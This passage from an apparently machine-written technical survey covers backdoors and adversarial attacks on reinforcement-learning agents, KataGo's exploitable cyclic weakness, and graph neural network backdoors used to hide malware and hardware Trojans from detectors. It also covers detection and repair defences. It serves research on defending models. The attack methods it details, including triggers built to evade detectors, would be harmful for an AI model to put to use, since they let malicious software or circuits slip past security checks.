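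Guo and colleagues also built an adaptive attack, in which the triggered agent loses slowly enough to avoid detection. The attack evaded PolicyCleanse in all four games, but its effect fell by more than 19.6%, and in three games the triggered agent did almost as well as a clean one. They conclude that attackers have little reason to use it. That holds for BackdooRL, whose victims must lose before the trigger fades from their memory, but a network with a longer memory might lose both slowly and reliably.

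Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, replace the trained opponent with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that many game-playing programs use. It builds a tree of possible opponent moves, plays them out in a simulator, and spends most of its effort on branches where the suspect does badly. Each move $a$ in state $s$ gets the score

$$Q(s,a) = r^{-} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

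where $r^{-}$ is the suspect's immediate loss and $s'$ is the next state. With $\gamma=0.9$, a move that costs the suspect 1 point now and allows a follow-up with a score of 10 gets a score of 10 itself. Joints can move in infinitely many ways, so the search tries some moves at random and others close to the best one so far.

The table shows the percentage of random seeds with which each method found a trigger within 1,000 games. The last three rows are for a controller that connects phones to a mobile network. The attacker's phone sends a sequence of misleading signal measurements.

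| Suspect agent | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse also needed fewer simulated steps to find a trigger for a humanoid, an average of 46 compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. It found no triggers in clean agents. With the ants, random moves did almost as well as PolicyCleanse, so those backdoors must respond to many movements besides the attacker's. Guo and colleagues noticed the same in Sumo, where an untrained opponent could set off the backdoor. Such backdoors are easy to find, and a customer might even find them by accident in ordinary testing.

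The search can still miss rare triggers, and it requires a simulator. Both methods also look for moves that make the agent perform badly. They would miss a backdoor that made a delivery robot take a particular route without lowering its reward, unless the defender had thought to look for that route.

### Repairing an agent or overriding it

After finding triggers, PolicyCleanse retrains the agent to respond to them properly. Plan2Cleanse leaves the agent unchanged and intervenes during play. When the opponent's move resembles a known trigger, Plan2Cleanse simulates 500 possible responses a few steps ahead and picks the best.

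| Win rate against the trigger | Ants | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| After PolicyCleanse | 40.3% | 39.7% |
| With Plan2Cleanse | 31.3% | 53.3% |

Before correction, the backdoored humanoid won 34.7% of its games, while a clean one won 47.0%. Plan2Cleanse raised the backdoored humanoid's win rate above the clean one's, so some of the gain probably comes from looking ahead, which would help any agent. Each correction takes about 2,000 simulated steps in these games. In the mobile network it takes about 50 steps, or 26 milliseconds, which is fast enough for that system.

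BehaviorGuard works without searching for triggers. It records how often an agent normally chooses each action, raises an alarm when the action probabilities move too far from that pattern, and then replaces about half of the agent's actions with typical ones. Yu, Yin and colleagues report that this raised the win rates of the MARNet teams from 21.9% to 96.9% and from 35.7% to 94.2%. In three of the BackdooRL games, it restored win rates to about the level of clean agents.

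The BackdooRL results are hard to interpret because BehaviorGuard, as published, scores probabilities over discrete actions, while joints in those games move continuously. The paper leaves continuous actions to future work. BehaviorGuard also needs a record of clean play, which may need updating whenever the agent meets a new kind of opponent. Yu, Yin and colleagues have not yet tested it against an attacker who trains the agent to keep its action probabilities close to normal.

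## Attacks on Go programs: weaknesses that nobody planted

An attacker trained BackdooRL's agents to lose after an opponent made certain moves. Leading Go programs also lose to opponents that play in particular strange ways, although nobody planted these flaws. The programs developed them during self-play, the ordinary training method in which a program plays millions of games against itself. An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to exploit such flaws in one fixed program.

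Most of the research concerns KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019. It was the strongest freely available Go program when researchers attacked it, and many professionals use it to practise and analyse games.

### The rules, and what a visit is

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. No move may recreate an earlier board position. Players may pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Each player then scores one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point that only their stones surround. White gets a few extra points for moving second.

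KataGo's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program then looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, the method Plan2Cleanse uses to find triggers. Each visit adds one position to a tree of possible continuations. To decide which of its own moves to explore next, KataGo picks the move $c$ with the highest

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+n(c)}$$

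where $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated chance of winning after the move, $\pi(c)$ is the probability the network gives it, $N$ is the number of visits to the current position, $n(c)$ is the number of those that tried the move, and $\alpha$ is a constant.

With $\alpha=1$ and $N=101$, a move with an average of 0.60, a probability of 0.5 and 79 visits scores $0.60+0.5\times10/80\approx0.66$. A rival with an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.2 and 9 visits scores $0.50+0.2\times10/10=0.70$, so it gets the next visit. If the network had given the rival a probability of only 0.01, the rival would have scored 0.51 and the first move would have got the visit. Search can therefore correct the network's mistakes, but only slowly when the network gives the right move a very low probability.

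With one visit per move, KataGo plays the move its network selects and is about as strong as a weak professional. Above about 128 visits, it is superhuman.

### Training an opponent against KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a much smaller network to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. Their adversary started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When looking ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies.

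A random network loses every game to a strong program and learns little from losing, so the researchers first trained the adversary against an early version of KataGo and switched to a later one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. In the longer of their two main training runs, they then kept increasing KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

### The pass attack and its patch

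The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo at one visit, after training that used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's own. It took one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the computer rules in use, the scattered stones stayed on the board, so KataGo got no points for the empty space around them. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by 134.5 points on average, one move before it lost by 86.

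Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them before counting. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, objected that the adversary therefore loses under realistic scoring. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under these computer rules, and that they had switched off its options for human-style play. The error was real, but a small amount of search (32 visits) was enough to stop the attack from working.

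The researchers also wrote a patch that let KataGo pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But the patch created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whoever plays first loses stones, so both players should pass, but the patched program had to play. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs.

### The cyclic attack

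When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program, the adversary found a different strategy. They describe one typical game, in which the adversary played White:

1. The adversary opened with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%.
2. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group in one quarter of the board that looked certain to die. Elsewhere it stayed near the edges and left the centre to KataGo.
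3. KataGo surrounded the small group with a chain of stones that looped round and joined up with itself.
4. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the loop from outside. This took more than 100 moves, and KataGo could have saved the loop with an easy move at almost any point.
5. After move 189, KataGo could no longer save it. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo had lost too many stones to recover.

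In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. The table shows how often the adversary won.

| KataGo's visits per move | Pass patch | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| 1 | No | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,007 of 1,052 |
| 4,096 | No | 973 of 1,000 |
| 1 million | No | 41 of 50 |
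| 10 million | No | 36 of 50 |

The adversary really captures the stones, so the objection about scoring doesn't apply. Its wins don't come from general skill at Go, since it ranked at about the level of a novice after playing over 2,300 games on a public server. Training it took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

More search helps KataGo but does not fully protect it. An expert on the research team picked ten lost games and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, but a winning move in eight of them with 500,000. However, adversaries trained against deeper search set traps that take more moves to complete. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion. Even ten million visits take over an hour per move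 on good home hardware.

Wu suggests that the network passes information from stone to stone around the loop without detecting when it has come full circle, so it counts the same liberties several times. This would explain why KataGo treats these groups as safe. Wang and colleagues found supporting evidence when they broke a loop by changing the colour of one stone. This hardly affected the true state of the game, but it greatly altered KataGo's evaluation and the activity of a few parts of one late layer.

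### Humans and other programs

The same adversary, without further training, won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These are low rates, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary was also predicting its opponents' replies with KataGo's network instead of their own.

People can adapt the attack better than the adversary can. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, then the strongest on the server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the cyclic attack against several more programs, including FineArt, which is not public. An attacker can therefore develop the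 method on an open program and use it on a closed one.

### Adding stones to the board

Lan and colleagues instead took positions from recorded games, added one or two meaningless stones, and checked whether the program then made a bad mistake. A stone counted as meaningless if it lay in settled territory and changed the chance of winning, as estimated by KataGo with 800 visits, by no more than 10 percentage points. A move counted as a bad mistake if it lowered that chance by at least 50 percentage points.

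In 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, the researchers tried to find at least one position per game where adding stones misled KataGo. At one visit they succeeded in every game. At 50 visits they made KataGo choose a losing move in 68% of the games and badly misjudge who was winning in 58%. Three amateur players who checked a sample of the results quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases. They could identify all the mistakes by networks playing without search, but only 70% of the mistakes by programs that searched.

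A real opponent can't add stones for both sides. Wang and colleagues point out that someone who could force KataGo to make a chosen move could just make it resign. These altered boards resemble a trigger pasted directly into an agent's observations, whereas the cyclic adversary, like the opponent in BackdooRL, has to reach the position through legal play.

Lan and colleagues noticed from the altered boards that the network relies heavily on which move came last. Averaging its output over two different orders of the same moves cut the success rate of one-stone attacks on its choice of move from 84% to 58%.

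### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games at one visit and none of 400 at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two defences they developed. The table gives each adversary's win rate and the total compute used to train it, as a percentage of the compute used to train the network it attacked. The 10% in the top row is lower than Wang and colleagues' 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo took more compute to train.

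| Network attacked | Adversary | Relative cost | Win rate (visits per move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% (4,096) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 13% | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger loop | 9% | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
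| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the final round | 26% | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Atari | 5% | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

The gift attack was new and involved no loop. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones, a mistake a human player would not make. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids this, so a group of the adversary's that had seemed dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained with the rule and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

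In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% over 200 games, and the cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3%. But after fairly brief further training, an older cyclic adversary learned to build larger loops and won 75% of its games against the May network.

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, the program nearly always beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but the final adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The training also made the program slightly weaker, and the original KataGo won 66% of games against it.

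A new adversary, trained after the nine rounds, leaves many of its own stones in atari, where the opponent could capture them on the next move. Meanwhile the program builds a long loop with small gaps in it. When the adversary threatens to cut through one of the gaps, the program fills it instead of capturing one of the exposed stones, and loses the whole loop on the next move. This attack takes little compute to find but rarely works at 4,096 visits.

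The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might have recognised loops better. Tseng and colleagues trained one through self-play until it reached the level of top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a version with further training won 78% at 65,536 visits. Training that adversary took 467% of the compute used to train the transformer, but the ratio is high mainly because the transformer was trained only briefly. Convolution is therefore unlikely to be the cause of the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might do better. The researchers suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may rarely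 encounter such loops.

### What the defences improved

Defending against a known attack takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, the defence used 282 GPU days and the attacks 5,114. New attacks have also come to need more compute. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU days in total, compared with 2,223 for the original adversary, and it was less reliable. But the compute used to train KataGo had grown even more, so an attack still needed about the same share of it as before.

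Some attacks also became harder for people to copy. Pelrine managed the gift attack at one visit but failed at 256 and 512. He needed over 20 attempts to copy the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He found the attack with larger loops much easier and used it to beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third try.

The May 2024 network was the last that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo's developers began releasing stronger and larger networks that same month, and these experiments don't show how well those networks handle loops. The earlier results suggest that testing them properly would require training a new adversary against them, even if the known attacks fail.

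### Shin Jin-seo's match in 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in an exhibition match with a two-stone handicap in his favour. The Korea Times describes calm, territorial play in the deciding game and reports no use of an exploit. The handicap gave Shin an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of that game, and the estimate never fell below 95%. He had studied KataGo for months, and said afterwards that he could not be sure of beating it consistently with the same handicap.

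Shin's win looks like ordinary strong play, so it is not evidence about whether the cyclic weakness remains. In contrast, Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, won while giving a KataGo bot nine stones, which is only possible by exploiting a specific flaw.

### How far the comparison with backdoors holds

The cyclic weakness would look much like a backdoor to someone checking a program before using it. KataGo plays superbly in normal games, and according to Wang and colleagues, nobody is known to have exploited the weakness in more than three years of public use. An opponent can cause the failure with legal moves in game after game. Researchers found the weakness by training an opponent to make the program fail, and PolicyCleanse looks for planted triggers in the same way.

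The weakness is less dependable than a well-made backdoor, because the attacker has to steer a long game towards the right kind of position and KataGo may escape by chance.

An investigator could also check whether other programs share the flaw. Programs that different teams trained separately share the cyclic weakness, which makes tampering an unlikely explanation. But a flaw found in only one program may still be natural. The gift adversary won no games against the 2022 version of KataGo, even at four visits, yet when Wu tested older networks on the positions it had produced, they misjudged those too. An investigator should therefore test other programs on the critical positions as well as replaying the adversary against them.

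PolicyCleanse flags an agent as backdoored whenever a search succeeds. By that rule, a search as thorough as Wang and colleagues' would have wrongly flagged KataGo.

A search can also stop too early. The first adversary found only the pass attack. The cyclic weakness was already there, but it was found only after the patch. A planted trigger could stay hidden in the same way behind a natural flaw that is easier to find. The result also depends on where the search starts. When Tseng and colleagues started an adversary from KataGo's own weights, it made no progress in 50 million training steps, although adversaries with other starting points had beaten the same network.

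Finally, natural flaws may be easier to find than planted ones. The cyclic adversary could improve gradually, because weaker versions of the attack already beat weaker versions of KataGo. A secret sequence of moves might offer no partial success to build on. For example, an attacker could train a Go program to collapse only if its opponent's first five stones went on five particular points in a particular order. There are about $361^5\approx 6\times10^{12}$ such sequences. The cyclic adversary trained on about a million games, and an opponent that tried random openings in that many games would have about a one in six million chance of hitting the right sequence.

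## Experiments on models that classify whole graphs

Networks that classify whole graphs often do security work, so some of the people whose data they check have a reason to fool them. A malware detector, for example, can read a program as a call graph, in which each node is a function and an edge joins two functions if one calls the other. The network then labels the whole graph malicious or benign. Someone who spreads malware would like a backdoor that makes the detector label any program benign once it contains a certain small subgraph. (Attacks on single nodes in one large network, which the next section covers, use similar triggers.)

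### A fixed subgraph

The attack by Zhang and colleagues requires access only to some of the training data, for instance because users contribute labelled examples. The attacker chooses the poisoning rate, the number of nodes in the trigger, $t$, and its density, the share of node pairs that an edge connects. With $e$ edges, the density is

$$\rho = \frac{2e}{t(t-1)}$$

By default, the trigger had 20% as many nodes as an average graph and a density of about 0.8, and the poisoning rate was 5%.

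For a malicious program with 20 functions, that means a trigger of four functions. The trigger might connect five of the six possible pairs. Suppose the attacker randomly picks functions 3, 8, 11 and 17, and only 3 and 8 are already connected. The attacker connects all the remaining pairs except 11 and 17, which adds four edges, and changes the program's label to "benign". The four functions keep their connections to the other 16.

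Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on models that classify Bitcoin transactions as illicit or legitimate, Twitter accounts as fake or genuine, and physicists into three research fields. Each graph showed one transaction, account or physicist with its direct neighbours. As a control, the last column of the table shows how often a network trained on clean data gave the target label to graphs with the trigger.

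| Dataset | Accuracy, clean network | Accuracy, backdoored network | Attack success | Success on the clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 73% | 70% | 78% | 51% |
| Twitter | 71% | 69% | 82% | 24% |
| Physicists | 78% | 75% | 75% | 52% |

The backdoor made a large difference on Twitter, but in the other two cases the trigger already misled the clean network about half the time. Rewiring a fifth of a graph changes much of the evidence the network uses.

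The exact subgraph used as the trigger hardly mattered. When the researchers generated a new random trigger of the same size and density for every Twitter graph, the attack still succeeded 81% of the time, so the network had evidently learned to recognise a type of structure. The trigger's position mattered more. Success fell to 28% when the trigger replaced the most densely connected part of each graph, where it probably stood out less.

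Zhang and colleagues tested whether a defender could find the trigger by looking for unusually dense clusters. Their search was given the trigger's size but found the trigger in only 2% to 13% of the graphs.

### Smoothing by deleting edges

They also adapted randomised smoothing to graphs, using 100 thinned copies of each graph instead of noisy ones. Each copy keeps a random 10% of the node pairs as they are, connected or not, and has no edges between the other pairs. The model classifies every copy, and the most common label is the final prediction.

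Let $p$ be the probability that a thinned copy gets the winning label, and $q$ the probability that a copy keeps none of the pairs that the trigger changed. The trigger can affect only the remaining copies, so it cannot change the result if

$$p-(1-q) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The program with 20 functions has 190 pairs, and each copy keeps 19. A four-node trigger changes up to six pairs, which gives $q\approx0.53$. Even if all 100 copies agree, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is at least 0.933. The left-hand side is then 0.46, which is too low for the guarantee to hold. With a three-node trigger, $q$ is about 0.73 and the left-hand side is 0.66, so the guarantee holds.

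For $k$ changed pairs, $q$ is roughly $0.9^k$, whatever the size of the graph. With these settings, the guarantee therefore never covers a trigger of more than three nodes, while the default trigger for Twitter had 13.

The defence can still work without a guarantee. Against the default Twitter trigger, it cut the attack's success rate by 39 percentage points and the model's accuracy by only 2. But when the trigger had 30% as many nodes as an average graph, the defence cut the success rate by less than 1 point.

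### A subgraph fitted to each input

As mentioned earlier, Xi and colleagues tampered with ready-made networks without knowing what classifier the user would add. Their Graph Trojaning Attack (GTA) therefore works on the list of numbers that the network produces for each graph, instead of on the final label. It has a two-level objective:

$$\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_{\theta^*}(G\oplus g)-f_{\theta^*}(G')\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_\theta(G)-f_{\theta_0}(G)\rVert$$

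Here $f_{\theta_0}$ is the original network, $G\oplus g$ is a graph with the trigger inserted, and $G'$ is a graph from the target class. The outer level brings the network's output for malicious programs with the trigger close to its output for benign ones. The inner level keeps the network's output for ordinary programs close to that of the original network.

Retraining the network after every change to the trigger would take too long, so the attacker alternates between small updates to the network and updates to a trigger generator. The generator is a second network that takes a few nodes and their surroundings as input and outputs new connections and features for those nodes. The attacker then searches each graph for the part that the trigger can replace with the fewest changes to edges.

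The table compares GTA with a version that optimises one trigger for all graphs. The triggers had three nodes, and the attacker had 1% of the data for the user's task.

| Original training | User's task | Success, one trigger | Success, GTA | Accuracy lost, GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs | Same | 94.4% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Toxicity of molecules | Activity against HIV | 95.5% | 98.0% | 1.4% |
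| Activity against HIV | Toxicity | 85.5% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| 456,000 molecules, many tasks | Activity against HIV | 97.5% | 99.0% | 1.2% |
| 456,000 molecules, many tasks | Toxicity | 86.0% | 96.4% | 0.1% |

The backdoor survived even though the user retrained the whole system, in four of the five cases for a different task. It still succeeded 90% to 99.5% of the time with three other types of classifier. For the last two rows, Xi and colleagues downloaded a public network and altered it, so an attacker does not need to train a good network first.

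An unchanged network perfectly satisfies the inner level of the objective as printed, and the generator would then be exploiting a weakness that nobody planted. The actual training presumably does more than the formula, but the published tables don't include a control like Zhang and colleagues', which tests the same triggers on the original network. It is therefore unclear from the tables how much of the success comes from the planted change.

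Fitting the trigger to each graph also defeated trigger inversion. Xi and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to search for the smallest change that would move all graphs into a given class. The results looked abnormal for networks with a single trigger, but GTA's results resembled those of a clean network. Thinning the graphs lowered GTA's success rate but also reduced accuracy.

### Whether the altered program still runs

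An attacker can use a modified call graph only if some working program has that graph. Xi and colleagues tested whether their attack could meet this condition, using 211 Android apps. They converted each app into a call graph, inserted the trigger and converted the result back into an app. They could add only calls that do nothing, and could raise but not lower the counts of certain instructions.

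The attack succeeded 96.2% of the time under these limits and 100% without them. When Xi and colleagues could change the calls but not the counts, it succeeded 94.3% of the time with the limits and 97.2% without. They also installed the altered apps and checked that these still worked and didn't crash. They concede that a defender could decompile an app and remove calls that do nothing, and that the method may not carry over to molecules, because it is hard to verify that a compound with the altered graph exists.

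### Unknown architectures and unchanged labels

GTA requires control of the network's weights. Yang, De Vel and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack*, assume an attacker who can only poison training data and doesn't know what kind of network the victim will train. Their attack, TRAP, has no subgraph trigger. The attacker trains a substitute network and calculates how each possible edge affects its loss for the target label. If $a_{uv}$ is 1 when nodes $u$ and $v$ are connected and 0 otherwise, each pair gets the score

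$$S(u,v) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{uv}}\,(2a_{uv}-1)$$

If the derivative of the loss for a missing edge is −0.3, the edge scores 0.3, and adding it should lower the loss. An existing edge with a derivative of 0.2 scores 0.2, and deleting it should also lower the loss. The attacker changes the five node pairs with the highest scores and relabels the graph.

The table gives success rates on Windows programs with 5% of the training data poisoned. The attacker's substitute was a graph convolutional network (GCN), and the other columns show results for architectures the attacker had not used.

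| Attack | GCN | GAT | GIN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed subgraph | 49% | 40% | 60% | 58% |
| GTA | 12% | 46% | 31% | 16% |
| TRAP | 76% | 72% | 61% | 61% |

GTA had succeeded every time on Windows programs when the attacker could alter the weights, so most of its effectiveness seems to depend on that access. TRAP transferred better and reduced accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on these programs. However, each figure comes from fewer than 70 triggered programs, and TRAP builds its triggers the way adversarial examples are built, so some would probably fool a clean network too. TRAP may also delete calls that the malware needs.

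Attackers who relabel graphs risk discovery, because an analyst who rechecked the poisoned examples would find malware marked as benign. Clean-label attacks avoid relabeling by putting the trigger only into training graphs that already have the target label. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) also leaves the labels unchanged. *BadImplant* (2026) itself studies attackers who want to choose among several target labels, but it describes a clean-label attack that also selects graphs that are hard to classify. Hard graphs make sense here because a network can classify an obviously benign program without learning the trigger.

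### Triggers within realistic limits

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, leave all edges alone and change only node features. They pick 20% of the nodes at random and give them all the same features, with values as high as three limits allow. Each value must lie within the range found in the graph and be of the right type, such as a whole number for an atomic number. The features of the whole graph, written as one long list, must also stay similar to the original:

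$$\frac{\langle X, X'\rangle}{\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert X'\rVert} > T$$

The example molecule has ten atoms, each with an atomic number, a valence and two coordinates. The attack sets two atoms to (6, 1, 15.6427, 9.0303), which gives a similarity of 0.7033, just above the chosen limit of 0.7. But the two atoms then have identical coordinates, which is physically impossible. The limits allow this because they only require the numbers to look normal. The main experiments used a looser limit of 0.5, and stricter limits reduced the attack's success.

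The attacker had access to 1% of the data. For the defence, Dong and colleagues removed 40% of the nodes from each copy of a graph and set 40% of the remaining features to zero. The table gives success rates on a GCN, without and with this defence.

| Dataset | Fixed subgraph | GTA | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity against HIV | 98% → 75% | 99% → 87% | 99% → 94% |
| Proteins | 98% → 70% | 100% → 89% | 98% → 96% |
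| Fingerprints | 94% → 70% | 98% → 88% | 99% → 96% |

Their attack probably survives because the altered nodes are scattered and share the same features, so any that remain can still act as the trigger. A subgraph trigger stops working when it loses a few nodes or edges.

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. On the same 1,113 proteins and the same type of network, the fixed-subgraph attack succeeded 98% of the time in this study but only 33% of the time in Yang and colleagues' tests, even though Yang's team poisoned more of the data. The two teams chose different target classes, which may explain part of the gap.

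Other researchers try to repair the network itself. According to *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025), earlier repair methods worked only for networks that classify nodes and usually needed a lot of clean data. The paper presents a method that also works for networks that classify whole graphs and needs little clean data.

### Hiding malicious circuits from a detector

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, for example one that leaks secret keys. Chip companies buy parts of their designs from outside suppliers, and a graph neural network called GNN4TJ checks such designs for Trojans. *PoisonedGNN* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2023) considers a company that pays an outsider to train this detector. The outsider plants a backdoor in the detector, and an accomplice sells the company a design that contains both a Trojan and the trigger.

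The trigger is a chain of inversions on an output signal, because a random subgraph would ruin a circuit, for instance by making two components drive the same wire. Each inversion turns every 0 into 1 and every 1 into 0, so an even number of them restores the original signal. For example, two inversions turn 1011 into 0100 and then back into 1011. In one example, the researchers added 12 inversions to a circuit that adds 8-bit numbers, which changed the graph but not the sums. Every added wire also switches during normal operation, so tests for unused circuitry don't flag the trigger.

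The software that turns a design into a physical layout removes the inversions because they are redundant. When Alrahis and colleagues processed a memory circuit with and without the trigger, the resulting lists of gates were identical. A finished chip would therefore contain the Trojan but not the trigger.

The attack hid every Trojan when the trigger had at least 30% as many nodes as the original circuit. But the detector's accuracy on clean circuits also fell, from an average of 82.5% to 57% with 20% triggers and 78% with 50% triggers. These figures are rough because each test set contained only five to eight circuits. The attack worked better on a second network, which detects stolen designs by comparing pairs of circuits. With a 20% trigger and 20% of the training data poisoned, this network missed every stolen design with the trigger and still judged all clean pairs correctly.

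In *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis*, Alrahis and Sinanoglu (2023) tried to preserve the Trojan detector's accuracy by training a separate network to recognise the trigger. The combined system reports a Trojan only if the original detector finds one and the second network finds no trigger. With 50% triggers, this hid every Trojan without reducing the detector's accuracy. But a customer who had specified the network's design, as in the stop sign example, could notice the extra network.

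The inversions are redundant, which also suggests a defence. A company could have its design software simplify each circuit, then check the result with a detector that reads lists of gates. The attacker would then need a trigger that survives simplification without changing what the circuit does.

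## Experiments on models that classify nodes in one graph

A company that looks for fake accounts on a social network has one large graph, in which each node is an account. It trains a model on labeled accounts and uses it on accounts that join later. The training accounts and the accounts an attacker later targets therefore belong to the same graph, and anything attached to one account can affect how the model classifies the accounts around it.

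*Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker could plant a backdoor in such a model. On a social network, an attacker can't easily change the friendships between other people's accounts, but can create a few fake accounts and link them to a real one. Many labels come from users' reports, so the attacker can also get some accounts mislabelled. The attacker attaches a trigger, usually three new nodes, to each of a few training nodes and gives those training nodes the target label. After training, the attacker can make the model assign the target label to an account by attaching a trigger to it.

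Most of these experiments use networks with two rounds of message passing, so a trigger influences every node within two edges of it. According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, the version of the Graph Trojaning Attack (GTA) for this task aims to make the model assign all the nodes in that range to the target class. This reach is a drawback for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because adding a trigger and a false label to a popular account could disturb many other predictions.

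In a typical test, researchers hide 20% of the nodes of a public graph, poison the rest and train a model on it. They then attach triggers to half of the hidden nodes to measure attack success, and use the other half to measure clean performance.

### Cutting edges between dissimilar nodes

Connected nodes tend to be similar, a tendency called homophily, because friends share interests and papers cite other papers on the same subject. The designs of the first triggers did not take this into account, which Dai and colleagues exploited in a simple defence. It computes the cosine similarity $\cos(x_u,x_v)$ between the features of each pair of connected nodes $u$ and $v$, then cuts the 10% of edges with the lowest values. They tested it on OGB-arxiv, a graph of 169,343 computer science papers in 40 subject areas, with citations as edges. GTA's success rate fell from 94.8% to 1.4%, and to 0.04%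 when they also discarded the labels of nodes that had lost an edge. They call the effect on accuracy negligible, but cutting edges in an unattacked graph reduced accuracy from 65.5% to 62.2%.

GTA needed 2,400 poisoned nodes to succeed 94.8% of the time. With 80 poisoned nodes, it succeeded 37.4% of the time, and attacks with random subgraphs succeeded less than 0.1% of the time.

### UGBA: triggers that resemble their neighbours

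Dai and colleagues designed their own attack, UGBA, to survive this defence and to need fewer poisoned nodes. It first trains a network on the clean graph and sorts the nodes of each class, apart from the target class, into clusters. Each node $v$ gets the score

$$m(v)=\lVert h_v-h_c\rVert+\lambda\deg(v)$$

where $h_v$ is the network's description of the node, $h_c$ is the centre of its cluster and $\deg(v)$ is its number of neighbours. A low score means that the node is typical and has few neighbours. A trigger that works on typical nodes should work on many others, and a false label on a node with few neighbours does little visible damage. (The paper says that UGBA picks the nodes with the highest scores, but this reasoning requires the lowest.)

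A second network then generates a trigger for each chosen node. The attacker trains it with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{attack}}+\beta\sum_{(u,v)}\max\big(0,\;T-\cos(x_u,x_v)\big)$$

where the sum covers every edge inside the trigger and the edge that attaches it. If the threshold $T$ is 0.8, an edge with a similarity of 0.6 adds 0.2 to the sum and an edge with 0.9 adds nothing. The attacker doesn't know the victim's network, so $L_{\text{attack}}$ measures how well the triggers fool a substitute that the attacker keeps retraining on the poisoned graph.

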